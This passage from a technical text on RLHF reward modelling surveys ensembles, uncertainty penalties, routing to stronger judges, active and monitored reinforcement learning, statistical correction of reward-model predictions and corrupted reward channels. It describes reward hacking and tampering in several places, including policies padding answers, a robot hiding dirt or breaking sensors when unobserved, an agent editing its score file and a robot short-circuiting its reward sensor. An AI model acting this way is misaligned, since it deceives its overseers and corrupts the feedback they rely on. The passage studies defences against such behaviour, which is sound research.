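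### Turning doubt into a lower reward

The first use of these estimates is to train the policy on a cautious reward, which is lower when the doubt is greater. With an ensemble, there are two common rules:

worst case: r(x, y) = minᵢ r̂ᵢ(x, y)

variance penalty: r(x, y) = r̄(x, y) − λV(x, y)

Either rule can reverse the ranking of two answers, as in this invented example with five reward models:

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Variance | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
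|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 0.004 | 1.00 |
| Unusual | 0.2, 0.6, 1.2, 1.6, 2.4 | 1.20 | 0.2 | 0.592 | 0.90 |

The unusual answer has the higher mean reward, but both cautious rules rank the familiar one first. The variance penalty does so only when λ exceeds 0.34.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the mean, the worst case and the variance penalty are all limits or approximations of one formula:

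r(x, y) = −β log E[ exp(−r̂/β) ]

E is the average over the plausible rewards, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. When β is very large, the formula gives the mean, and when β is close to zero, it gives the lowest score. In between, the first two terms of its expansion are the mean minus V/(2β), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β), so a weaker KL penalty means a larger variance penalty. The unusual answer scores 0.94 at β = 1 and 0.23 at InstructGPT's β of 0.02, barely above the lowest of its five scores.

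### The first test on language models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested the two rules with a gold model in place of raters, as Gao and colleagues had done. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion, and the learned reward models between 7 million and 1.3 billion. The five members of each ensemble were trained on the same 46,000 pairs of answers and differed only in the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. In half of the experiments, Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between raters.

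The experiments used best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. With 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles raised the final gold reward about 30% above the average for a single reward model when the labels were correct, and about 75% when a quarter of them were wrong. With wrong labels, the gold reward eventually fell when the ensemble's predictions were simply averaged, but not when either of the two cautious rules was used.

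Over-optimisation was harder to control with PPO, which moves the policy further. The cautious rules reduced it but stopped it only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, stopping it took a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward. When the policy trained on the mean with noisy labels, disagreement between the five models grew about 2.5-fold, as expected if the policy were moving towards answers that one or two of them overrated. Disagreement grew by only about 20% under a variance penalty, which may explain why caution helped.

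Ensembles of four or five reward models gave most of the benefit, and the gains persisted when the reward models were almost as large as the policy. With five models, though, all five must stay in memory and score every answer during training.

### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble helps only if its members make different mistakes. Members that start from the same pretrained language model share its representation of text, so they may extrapolate from the ratings in the same way. To measure this, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each pretrained model, for a total of 25 at each size.

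On held-out data, the 25 reward models for each task and size were about equally accurate, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. But when used to select one of the same 16 answers, two reward models with different pretraining chose differently more than half the time. Reward models with the same pretraining as the one used for selection also overrated the selected answers, so their agreement was weak evidence that those answers were good.

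Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining did best. In best-of-n summarisation with the largest reward models, the summaries they chose beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in later training and 85.3% for a single reward model. Under reinforcement learning, the judge's scores eventually fell for many of the single models and ensembles with shared pretraining, but fell for ensembles with varied pretraining only at the smallest model size. Scores from a second judge, which had not been trained on the same preference data, showed more over-optimisation, so the first judge probably shared some of the ensembles' errors.

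Even varied pretraining left some failures untouched:

- Lists appeared in about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the helpfulness data. After training on the ensemble, they appeared in about half of the policy's answers.
- Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they shared with the source text. Raters had shown only a slight preference for length and copying.
- Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong.

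The reward models' preference for lists looks like a shared prediction error, since the raters did not generally favour lists. The preferences for length and copying are more ambiguous, because the raters had them too and the models exaggerated them.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for cases near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They used human ratings and mostly larger reward models, and their results are less favourable than those of Coste and colleagues. They found little benefit in combining the members' scores cautiously. Taking the mean usually did as well as any other rule, and taking the lowest score did worse. Cautious rules did slightly better only with their smaller models on summarisation. This is consistent with the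 work of Coste and colleagues, whose main results came from small, noisily trained reward models.

### Caution with a single reward model

The last-layer formula avoids one weakness of ensembles, because its uncertainty estimate keeps growing as h moves away from the rated answers. It also adds negligible compute to running the network. For a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, where h has 4,096 numbers, each estimate takes about 17 million multiplications.

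Zhang and colleagues use it in adversarial policy optimisation (AdvPO), which applies caution to the policy as a whole instead of to each answer. Among all the final-layer weights that are consistent with the ratings, AdvPO finds those that make the policy look worst compared with a set of reference answers, and trains the policy against them. The minimum has a closed form:

average r̂ of the policy − average r̂ of the references − b · √( gᵀ M⁻¹ g )

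Here g is the average h of the policy's answers minus the average h of the reference answers. Suppose two answers differ from the references in opposite directions, (0, 1) and (0, −1). A rule that penalises each answer separately lowers both scores. But any error in the weights that overrates one answer underrates the other by the same amount, so the errors cancel in their average. AdvPO applies no penalty because g is zero.

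The researchers trained policies on human preference data for dialogue and summarisation, then compared them by combining GPT-4's verdicts with human labels. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that AdvPO won and lost; the rest were ties.

| AdvPO against | Dialogue: won / lost | Summaries: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 31 / 20 | 75 / 18 |
| PPO with the same reference answers | 35.5 / 25 | 55 / 39 |
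| Last-layer doubt, with a penalty per answer | 36 / 24.5 | 67 / 30 |
| Ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models | 43 / 30.5 | 77 / 20 |

Much of AdvPO's advantage over PPO on summaries came from the reference answers, since the margin shrank from 57 points to 16 when PPO used them too. The ensemble in the comparison had the same total size as AdvPO's reward model, so each member was less than half as large and probably less accurate. The derivation also assumes an infinitely wide network.

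Liu and colleagues made best-of-n more cautious by choosing the answer with the highest lower limit instead of the highest score. They drew 42,306 comparisons from a survey of 1,500 people in 75 countries and trained on 80% of them. They graded the chosen answers with a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model. The cautious choice scored 0.7% to 2.2% higher than the ordinary one, depending on the number of candidates. Across four variants of best-of-n, it was better in 17 of 20 comparisons. The gains are small and were reported without margins of error, but they require almost no extra computing.

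The intervals are more striking when they show that a small difference in score is unreliable. Two film reviews scored 0.494 and 0.472, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.14 to 1.18, so the reward model had no basis for preferring either, even though the second review mistakenly cast Will Smith as James Cameron. Two cocktail recipes scored 1.445 and −0.101, and the interval ran from 0.38 to 2.71, so the first was clearly ahead. The intervals are probably too wide, because Liu and colleagues add the two answers' variances as if the errors were independent. Both scores use the same estimated weights, so part of the error should cancel in the difference.

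*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses uncertainty to reweight the training signal in GRPO, an algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. It reports less exploitation of the reward model on three preference datasets. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers the reward to account for the model's uncertainty and for noise in the ratings. It reports a 93.6% drop in such exploitation, but the experiments used small grid worlds, which are much simpler than language.

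### Choosing what to have judged

Being cautious about uncertain rewards steers the policy away from answers the reward model is unsure about, some of which may be excellent. A second use of uncertainty is to choose which answers to send to a person or a stronger judge. Christiano and colleagues tried this by showing raters the clips on which three networks disagreed most, but on some tasks it worked worse than choosing clips at random.

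Cercola and colleagues use their Bayesian estimate to choose pairs of answers. For each prompt, the system draws one set of weights from the distribution of plausible weights and picks the answer that scores highest under them. It then picks a second answer based on how strong that answer is and how uncertain its chance of losing to the first is. A setting α controls the balance between the two. At 0, only uncertainty counts, and at 1, only strength does.

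With 1,400 comparisons, the reward model's accuracy on new pairs was 56.1% under random selection and 59.7% at the best setting, averaged over three runs. With 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 54.9% and 63.5%, from a single run. The best setting in that larger test was α = 1, which ignores uncertainty when choosing the rival, so the gain isn't good evidence for seeking out uncertain pairs. Random selection also did slightly worse with 2.5 times as much data, which suggests the experiment was noisy. Another reward model served as the rater, the language model had only 70 million parameters, and the researchers didn't train a policy to completion to see whether it improved.

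Xu and colleagues tested routing to a stronger judge on a larger scale. Their fast reward model had 8 billion parameters and learned from 6,766 human comparisons. The judge was DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before giving a verdict. The fast model computes its doubt about a pair from a last-layer formula much like the Bayesian one:

u = √( 1 + λ · φᵀ Σ φ )

φ is a transformed version of the internal state for the pair, Σ is the estimated covariance of the final weights, and λ is a scaling factor. If u exceeds a threshold, the judge decides. The formula aims to isolate epistemic uncertainty, because a judge can't settle a question on which raters are evenly split.

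On RM-Bench, a benchmark of 11,943 pairs in which style often points to the wrong answer, routing gave these results:

| Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent | Time, uncertain pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% | 518 s |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 s |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 2,200 s |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 s |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5,642 s |

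Sending the most uncertain 26.7% of pairs to the judge achieved 43% of the possible gain, compared with 27% for the same number of pairs chosen at random. The advantage is smaller when measured by time instead of number of calls, because the judge takes longer on uncertain pairs. In the 2,615 seconds that random routing needed to reach 77.1%, uncertainty-based routing would have reached roughly 79%.

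The benefit to a trained policy was modest. On Arena-Hard, a test in which a strong model compares answers to difficult prompts, the starting policy won 24.5% of comparisons. Training with the fast model alone raised this to 28.1%. Sending about 18% of pairs to the judge raised it to 29.8% when the pairs were chosen for their uncertainty and 28.5% when they were chosen at random.

Routing uncertain pairs to a language model also changes what the reward measures. On those pairs, the policy learns from the language model's own judgment instead of a prediction of what raters would say. This helps if the language model's errors are less serious than the reward model's. Xu and colleagues note that the same router could send uncertain pairs to people instead, which would supply new ratings where they are most useful for training the reward model.

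### When the models are confident and the raters are wrong

All these methods estimate uncertainty about what raters would say. In the earlier example with three answers, raters gave the wrong but persuasive answer 0.8 and the correct one 0.6. Suppose persuasive answers are common in the rated data, so five reward models score the wrong answer between 0.78 and 0.82. Terse correct answers are rarer, so the models score the correct one between 0.5 and 0.7. The worst-case rule then lowers the wrong answer's score to 0.78 and the correct one's to 0.5, which widens the wrong answer's lead from 0.2 to 0.28.

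More ratings would bring the five models closer to 0.8 and 0.6, and varied pretraining wouldn't help, because the models would be predicting the raters' choices correctly. Liu and colleagues' confidence intervals have the same limitation. They allow for careless or perverse raters, but the "true" reward inside the interval is still the one that best explains people's choices. If the persuasive answer misleads reliable and unreliable raters alike, the interval narrows around the wrong value.

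A router doesn't catch the mistake either. It sends a pair to the stronger judge only when the reward model's uncertainty is high, and here the uncertainty is low, so the persuasive answer never reaches the judge.

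## Correcting many predictions with a few ratings

If people rate a random sample of answers, and not only those with uncertain predictions, their ratings also reveal errors in confident predictions. Developers can then use these few ratings to correct the predictions for all the other answers. For this to work, developers have to train the model to earn high ratings from people, and use the predictions to estimate those ratings without having people rate every answer.

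### Rewards that appear only sometimes

Paul Christiano proposed this arrangement in a May 2016 essay and called it semi-supervised reinforcement learning. An agent attempts a task over many episodes, and its performance in all of them counts, but it sees its reward in only some, either a random selection or the ones it asks about.

Suppose the real reward for an office-cleaning robot is a detailed evaluation, in which a person inspects the office for hours. An easier signal, such as a button the user presses when pleased, is available every day. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the button would make button presses the goal. In Christiano's version, a press is only evidence about what is good. If the robot hides dirt under a rug, the user may still press the button. The robot can learn that presses mean little on days when it does this, but only if the evaluator looks under the rug and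 gives it a bad rating.

The simplest approach is to ignore every episode without a reward. If 1% of episodes show one, learning then takes about 100 times as many episodes. Christiano's proposals for using the rest included:

- training a reward model on the episodes with rewards and using its predictions in the others, as the Atari experiments later did;
- letting the agent ask for the rewards that would teach the reward model most;
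- using all episodes to learn what each action leads to, which requires no rewards;
- using the observed sequences of events to improve the value function, since the value of a situation depends on the situations that follow it.

He suggested scoring a learning run by N + 1000F, where N is the number of training episodes, F is the number of rewards revealed, and lower is better. A run with a million episodes and 500 revealed rewards would score 1.5 million. A run with 200,000 episodes and 5,000 revealed rewards would score 5.2 million, which is worse even though the run was shorter.

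He proposed testing this with an Atari game that shows the score on the screen but reveals the reward only occasionally. A good algorithm should learn from a few rewards that the displayed score predicts them, and then improve almost as fast as if it saw every reward. In a harder version, the agent can change the display without scoring any points. The 2017 experiments with human raters blacked out the score, so they didn't test whether an agent can learn when to trust a readily available signal.

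Sometimes rewards are available in one setting, such as a laboratory, but not in others. In *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016) inferred the reward in the settings without one, and reported that this worked better than training a reward model directly on the known rewards.

### Paying to see the reward

If the agent decides when to look at its reward, it has to weigh the value of the information against its cost. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, a paper first presented at a 2016 workshop, formalised this choice. At each step, the agent picks an action and decides whether to pay a query cost c to see the resulting reward. Its goal is to maximise

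Σ ( r_t − c · q_t )

where q_t is 1 if it pays and 0 if it doesn't. Rewards that it never sees still count. The agent can ask only about its current action, and the answer comes immediately.

*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) describes a hypothetical medical trial with this structure. The two treatments are cheap, but evaluating their results costs £5,000 per patient. After 200 patients, the measured difference between the treatments is tiny, and the doctors must decide whether another evaluation is worth the money.

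Standard exploration methods fail here because they never choose to observe the reward, which subtracts c from the agent's return. An optimistic agent assumes the best plausible reward wherever it is unsure and acts as if that assumption were true, so it has no reason to observe the reward. Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one plausible set of rewards at random and acts on it, fails for the same reason. An agent that learns the value of each option by trial and error learns not to observe the reward, because acting and observing is always worth c less than acting alone.

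The cost also makes learning slower. Suppose the average rewards of two options differ by a small gap Δ. Telling the options apart takes roughly 1/Δ² observations. In the ordinary problem, each observation of the worse option loses Δ, so finding the better one loses about 1/Δ in total, while choosing the worse one for all n rounds loses nΔ. These two losses are equal at Δ = n^(−1/2), which gives a worst-case loss of about n^(1/2). If every observation costs c, finding the better option costs about c/Δ², which equals nΔ at Δ = (c/n)^(1/3). The worst-case loss is then about c^(1/3) · n^(2/3). Over a million rounds with c = 1, that is about 10,000, compared with 1,000 in the ordinary problem.

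Krueger and colleagues show that with a fixed set of options, the best plan is to query the reward for a while and then stop for good. If a query isn't worth making now, it will be worth even less next round, because the agent will have learned nothing new and will have fewer rounds left to use the answer. Finding the exact stopping point is impractical, because the computation grows as n^(2K) for n rounds and K options that either succeed or fail. With six options and 10,000 rounds, that is 10⁴⁸ steps.

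Considering one query at a time doesn't work either, since a single result rarely changes which option looks best. The researchers' rule therefore estimates m, the number of queries it would take for the second-best option to catch up with the best. The agent keeps paying as long as

c · m < α · (expected loss from committing now)

where α is a setting. With c = 2, m = 20 and α = 1, it pays if committing now would lose more than 40. In simulations, the rule never quite beat the best alternative but coped better with different query costs.

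The advice to collect ratings early and then stop doesn't apply to a policy that keeps producing new kinds of behaviour. The Pong policies trained only on early ratings show what can go wrong. Krueger and colleagues also note that when actions change the agent's situation, it may be best to learn first where actions lead, which requires no queries, and query later.

Some rewards aren't worth asking for. Schulze and Evans give the example of a task in which the agent's first moves are forced and its only choice comes at a fork. The rewards of the forced moves can't affect any decision, so the agent should ask for rewards only at the fork. A reward model trained only on those answers might have poor accuracy over the whole task and still identify the best policy.

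Their algorithm simulates many possible futures, including ones in which the agent gives up some reward to ask for information and then uses it. Asking is worthwhile only if the agent uses the answer well for many rounds afterwards, so the algorithm needed 200,000 simulations per decision to handle a choice between an option that succeeds 20% of the time and one that succeeds 80%. With 15 rounds to play, it still favoured not asking after 100,000 simulations.

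On 25 random problems with five situations and three actions each, the algorithm earned an average of 60.2 points, while a simple rule that requests a rating for each action the first N times earned 55.7. On the hardest fork problem, with ten situations and 50 episodes, the simple rule earned 42.9 and the algorithm earned 32.9. The algorithm's planning helped only when the problem was small enough to simulate well.

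### When someone else controls the view

In practice, whether an agent sees a reward depends on more than whether it chooses to request it. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot that learns from its owner's reactions and from sensors in the home. If it spills water while the owner is out, nobody reacts, but the spill is still bad. The robot shouldn't learn that any behavior is acceptable when nobody is watching, or that breaking a sensor is a good way to avoid criticism.

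Their framework treats the task and the monitor as two linked processes. The task produces a reward r^E at every step, and the monitor determines what the agent sees, which is either a number or the symbol ⊥, meaning "unobservable". The monitor has its own states, such as whether the owner is home, and its own reward r^M, which can represent the cost of being watched. The agent maximises

Σ γ^(t−1) · ( r^E_t + r^M_t )

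where γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The sum includes every r^E, seen or unseen. Active reinforcement learning is the special case in which a single action always reveals the reward for a fee.

*Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) uses a simple corridor to show why exploration is hard in this setting. A small coin lies next to the agent at the left end and a large coin at the right end, but the agent sees what coins are worth only after pressing a button that gives negative reward. An optimistic agent assumes both coins are valuable and takes the nearer one. It sees no reward, so nothing corrects its estimate, and it takes the same coin every time.

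The solution separates exploring from collecting reward. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each situation. If N is the lowest of these counts after t steps, the agent goes to try the least-tried action whenever (log t)/N exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, it does what it currently thinks is best. With a threshold of 1, the lowest count would be about nine after 10,000 steps. The agent learns how to reach the least-tried action from its own movements, which it can always observe, so it can explore even when rewards are hidden.

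The researchers tested the method on small grid worlds with five kinds of monitor. One hid nonzero rewards at random half of the time, and another revealed them only after a correct sequence of penalized actions. Over 100 runs of each test, it was the only one of six methods to find the best policy in the vast majority of runs for every combination of grid world and monitor. Hiding rewards at random was enough to make the optimistic agent settle on a poor policy. But the method relies on counting visits to every situation, which is impossible for a language model because it almost never sees the same text twice.

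An agent may never see some rewards, for example in a room without sensors. Kazemipour, Taylor and Bowling (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, prove that their algorithm still converges to a minimax-optimal policy, which does as well as possible under the worst rewards that fit what the agent has seen. They also give the first bound on performance after a limited amount of experience. They compare a hidden reward to an absent supervisor, who would give the same rewards if present.

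A reward model fills such gaps by generalising. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) trained neural networks to predict the hidden rewards of a robot that waters eight plants on a 10 × 10 grid. The robot gains a point for watering a dry plant and loses one for watering a wet plant. It performed nearly as well as possible even in some cases that are formally unsolvable, meaning that no policy is best for all the rewards that fit the observations. Neural networks can do this when the unseen plants resemble the seen ones, but generalising can cause harm when they don't, for example if a robot that has learned to water ordinary plants also waters a cactus. To prevent this, Mohammedalamen and Bowling train the policy against the worst few of many plausible reward models, which is a form of the caution described in the previous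 section.

The convergence proofs for monitored processes assume a truthful monitor, which either shows the exact reward or hides it. In RLHF, this amounts to assuming that every rating equals the true reward, so the proofs cover missing ratings but not incorrect ones.

### Correcting an average

A few ratings can also correct a large number of predictions without any exploration. Let a reward model score N answers and let people rate a random n of them. The corrected estimate of the average rating is

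average r̂ over all N answers + average (rating − r̂) over the n rated answers

The first term is precise but may be biased, and the second measures that bias. On average, the two r̂ terms cancel and leave the average rating, however bad the reward model is. Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator, and in machine learning it is the basis of prediction-powered inference.

Suppose 10,000 predictions average 0.80, on a scale with no fixed limits, and 200 random ratings are on average 0.15 lower than the predictions for the same answers. The corrected estimate is 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65. Its precision depends on how much each quantity varies. Say that the standard deviation is 0.40 for the predictions, 0.48 for the ratings and 0.30 for the differences between them. The standard error is then

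√( 0.40²/10,000 + 0.30²/200 ) ≈ 0.022

The 200 ratings alone give a standard error of 0.48/√200, or 0.034. The predictions therefore make 200 ratings as informative as about 490 would be without them. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the correction, so adding predictions for a million more answers would hardly reduce it. The predictions alone would give an estimate with a standard error of only 0.004, but the estimate would be wrong by about 0.15.

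A poor reward model can make the corrected estimate less precise than one based on the ratings alone. With these standard deviations, this happens when the correlation between predictions and ratings is below about 0.42. Multiplying every prediction in both terms of the formula by a factor λ between 0 and 1 fixes this. At λ = 0 the predictions have no effect, and at λ = 1 the formula is unchanged. The best λ is the covariance of ratings and predictions divided by the variance of the predictions, which is 0.94 in this example.

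The choice of which answers to rate can easily bias the estimate. Suppose the reward model overrates 1,000 unusual answers by 0.50 and the other 9,000 by 0.11, or about 0.15 on average. If raters see only the unusual answers, developers subtract 0.50 instead of 0.15, and the estimate drops to 0.30. Developers can still have unusual answers rated more often, as long as they know each answer's chance of selection and divide its correction by that chance. Every answer needs some chance of selection, including those the reward model scores with high confidence.

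The ratings must also be new to the reward model. If it had memorised the 200 ratings in training, every difference would be zero and the estimate would stay at 0.80. When ratings are scarce, developers can divide them into five groups and compare each group with the predictions of a reward model trained on the other four. During continuous training, they need only record each prediction before the reward model is trained on the corresponding rating.

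Scores from reward models trained on comparisons have no fixed zero point, so they can't be subtracted from a rating. The correction still works for win rates. The reward model predicts the probability that a rater prefers the policy's answer to a reference answer, and the correction is the rater's actual choice (1 for the policy's answer, 0 for the reference) minus that probability.

### Correcting the training signal

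The same idea works for training a policy. The basic policy gradient multiplies each answer's reward by ∇log π(y), the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to make that answer more likely. The corrected gradient is

average of r̂(y) · ∇log π(y) over all answers + average of ( rating − r̂(y) ) · ∇log π(y) over the rated ones

On average, the corrected gradient equals the gradient from rating every answer, provided that the current policy wrote the answers, raters saw a random sample of them and the reward model hadn't trained on their ratings. The KL penalty needs no correction because the computer can calculate it exactly.

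In effect, each unrated answer gets the reward model's prediction r̂ as its reward, and each rated answer gets r̂ + (rating − r̂)/q, where q is the share of answers that people rate. If the reward model scores a padded answer at 0.9, raters score it at 0.3, and q is 1%, the policy gets 0.9 for that answer 99% of the time and −59.1 the other 1%. The average is 0.3, the same as the raters' score, so the policy no longer benefits from padding.

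Rating one percent of the 256,000 answers in InstructGPT's training, or 2,560 answers, would take a person only 128 hours at three minutes each, but the correction makes the reward noisy. The corrected reward for this one kind of answer has a standard deviation of about 6, ten times the error being corrected. Averaging over a batch of 512 such answers reduces the noise to 0.26, but real batches contain many kinds of answer, and only about five of the 512 would have ratings. Limiting the reward to no less than −10 would make training steadier, but the average reward for padding would then be 0.79, and most of the error would return.

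Retraining the reward model on the ratings is less noisy than using them to correct the gradient. One rating of a padded answer then lowers the predictions for similar answers too. But the retrained model may still be wrong on average, because it may generalise the correction too far or not far enough. Developers can use each rating first to correct the gradient and then to retrain the reward model.

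### Using ratings of an older policy's answers

Ratings become outdated as the policy changes, because they describe answers that the old policy wrote. Importance weighting compensates by giving each rated answer the weight

w(y) = π_new(y) / π_old(y)

If the new policy writes an answer three times as often as the old policy did, that answer's rating counts three times. The weighted average of the old ratings then estimates the average rating of the new policy's answers.

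Adding a reward model gives a doubly robust estimator:

average r̂ over the new policy's answers + average w(y) · ( rating − r̂(y) ) over the old rated answers

Its name comes from the formula for its bias. If ŵ is the weight that the developer uses and w is the correct one, the bias is

average over the old answers of ( ŵ − w ) · ( r_H − r̂ )

The bias is zero if either the weights or the reward model is correct, because one factor in every product is then zero.

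A small example shows both cases. The old policy wrote 80% short answers and 20% long ones, while the new policy writes 40% short and 60% long. Raters give short answers 0.6 and long ones 0.3, so the correct average for the new policy is 0.42. One reward model agrees with the raters, while a faulty one gives long answers 0.9. The wrong weights come from wrongly assuming that 30% of the old answers were long.

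| Method | Correct weights | Wrong weights |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reward model alone | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Reweighted ratings alone | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Doubly robust, faulty reward model | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Doubly robust, correct reward model | 0.42 | 0.42 |

If both parts are wrong, the estimator has no special protection. Here it does worse than the reweighted ratings alone.

For comparisons, the formula uses predicted and actual choices instead of scores, and each weight covers both answers in the pair. If the weights are right, the correction works even when the reward model is wrong, including when it wrongly assumes that preferences form a single ranking. A developer whose own language model wrote the rated answers can calculate the weights exactly. Public datasets often mix answers from people and many different models, so π_old has to be estimated, and the quality of the reward model then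 matters.

### Reweighting old ratings or collecting new ones

Correct weights remove the bias but can make the estimate very noisy. A long answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the new policy makes each of 200 tokens just 5% more likely, the weight is about 17,000, and one answer can outweigh all the others.

The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, the number of new ratings that would be about as informative as the reweighted old ones. It is roughly the number of ratings divided by the average of w². For best-of-n sampling, that average is n²/(2n − 1), so one can calculate what remains of 10,000 ratings of the original policy's answers:

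| New policy | KL divergence | Effective ratings left from 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 | 0.64 nats | 4,375 |
| Best of 16 | 1.84 nats | 1,211 |
| Best of 100 | 3.61 nats | 199 |
| Best of 1,400 | 6.25 nats | 14 |

Comparisons lose more, because both answers need a weight. For best-of-16, 10,000 comparisons are worth about 147 new ones.

Reward model training can also use the weights, by multiplying each comparison's loss by its weight. The reward model then fits best on the answers that the current policy writes. The weights matter only if the model can't fit the raters' judgements everywhere, because a flexible enough model with enough data would learn the same function with or without them.

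For example, let the reward model be a straight line that predicts the reward from an answer's length, fitted by least squares:

| Length | Old share | New share | Weight | Rater reward | Ordinary fit | Reweighted fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 45% | 5% | 0.11 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| 200 words | 45% | 45% | 1 | 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| 300 words | 10% | 50% | 5 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.54 |

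The ordinary fit is based on the old policy's answers, which are mostly short, and it predicts that longer is always better. This is why the new policy writes long answers. The reweighted fit correctly scores 300-word answers below 200-word ones. But because the new policy rarely writes 100-word answers, the reweighted fit scores them highest, even though raters like them least. A policy trained on this fit for long enough would move to short answers, so the developer has to recalculate the weights as the policy changes, preferably in small steps.

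Reweighting also can't supply information that the old ratings lack. If the old policy almost never wrote a certain kind of answer, the estimate depends on a few heavily weighted ratings or on none. New ratings avoid this problem. For a policy as far from its starting point as best-of-100, about 200 new ratings match the 10,000 old ones, and a person could provide them in ten hours. Reweighting takes almost no work, so it is better suited to the small changes in the policy between rounds of rating.

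In iterated training, developers train the policy, collect ratings of its new answers, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted implies that going from 4 rounds to 16 would add only as much ground-truth reward as going from 1 to 4, though they didn't test this.

Developers also have to decide what to carry over between rounds. Keeping old ratings helps the reward model continue to score earlier bad answers low, but too many of them can outweigh the new ones, which is why the Atari system dropped its oldest comparisons. Continuing with the current policy takes less computing than restarting from the reference policy, but any bad behavior it has learned remains until training with the new reward model removes it. Restarting removes that behavior immediately, but also loses the useful progress.

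### Which error the ratings correct

All these methods estimate the average rating, so they correct prediction error but not rating error. In the earlier example, they raise the predicted reward for the wrong but persuasive answer from 0.7 to the raters' 0.8, although the true reward is 0.

The result changes if the scarce labels are better than ordinary ratings, for example because they come from an expert with more time. The same formula can then use ordinary ratings in place of the predictions and the expert's labels in place of the ratings. If the expert recognises that the persuasive answer is wrong and gives it 0, the correction becomes −0.8. The correction now measures how far ordinary raters differ from the expert, which includes rating error to the extent that the expert is right.

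This kind of check needs few labels to show whether raters are too generous on average. If they overrate answers by 0.15 and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.30, as in the first example, 16 expert verdicts are enough to put the average error two standard errors from zero. Correcting the rewards in training takes far more labels, because the policy has to learn which answers the raters overrate.

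## Keeping the agent from influencing its own ratings

A random sample of ratings can correct a reward model only if the policy can't interfere with the ratings. A policy that acts in the world may be able to interfere. For example, an assistant trained on its user's satisfaction could gradually shift the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, and a software agent could edit the file that stores its scores. Both are forms of tampering, which raises the feedback without improving what the feedback is supposed to measure. Collecting more ratings doesn't help if the policy can tamper with the new ones in the same way.

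### True reward and observed reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, extend the standard model of reinforcement learning, which has states, actions, rules for moving between states and a reward for each state. They add a corruption function C, which stands between the true reward and the reward the agent sees:

observed reward(s) = C_s( true reward(s) )

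The subscript allows the corruption to differ from state to state. Where the feedback is accurate, C_s returns the true reward unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so in that state C_s turns every true reward into 1, the maximum. The same notation covers software bugs, badly written scoring rules and deceived supervisors, so corruption includes ordinary rating error as well as tampering.

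Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its regret, or shortfall in true reward. They prove that if every reward function and every corruption function is possible, no agent can do well in all cases, because every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror world. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and the mirror world replaces every true reward r with 1 − r. Its corruption function maps 1 − r to the observed reward that the original function gives for r, so the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds and behaves the same way. The agent's true rewards in the two worlds therefore add up to 1 at every step.

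Suppose that over 100 steps, the best policy in the first world earns 90 and the worst earns 10. In the mirror world, the policy that earned 10 earns 90. An agent that earns 70 in the first world has a regret of 20 there. It earns 30 in the mirror world, where its regret is 60. The two regrets add up to 80 for any agent, so at least one of them is 40 or more.

The robot can't solve its problem just by distrusting the shower and baking cakes instead, because its observations would fit equally well if the reward for cakes were corrupt and the shower's were correct.

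Limiting the amount of corruption isn't enough either. Everitt and colleagues consider an agent built with the knowledge that only a few states are corrupt, which treats observed rewards purely as evidence about true ones. With 100 risky states, of which at most two are corrupt, its average regret can still approach 0.99 per step, because the state that looks best may be corrupt and the agent's only evidence about its reward is the faulty reading from that state.

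Quantilisation, which chooses at random among all states with high observed rewards, reduces the danger because it is unlikely to pick one of a few corrupt states. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, it loses at most about 0.06 reward per step, assuming that high true rewards are common and the agent can stay in any state. Like best-of-n sampling with a small n, quantilisation gives up some predicted reward to avoid the extreme scores where errors are concentrated.

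### Feedback about other situations

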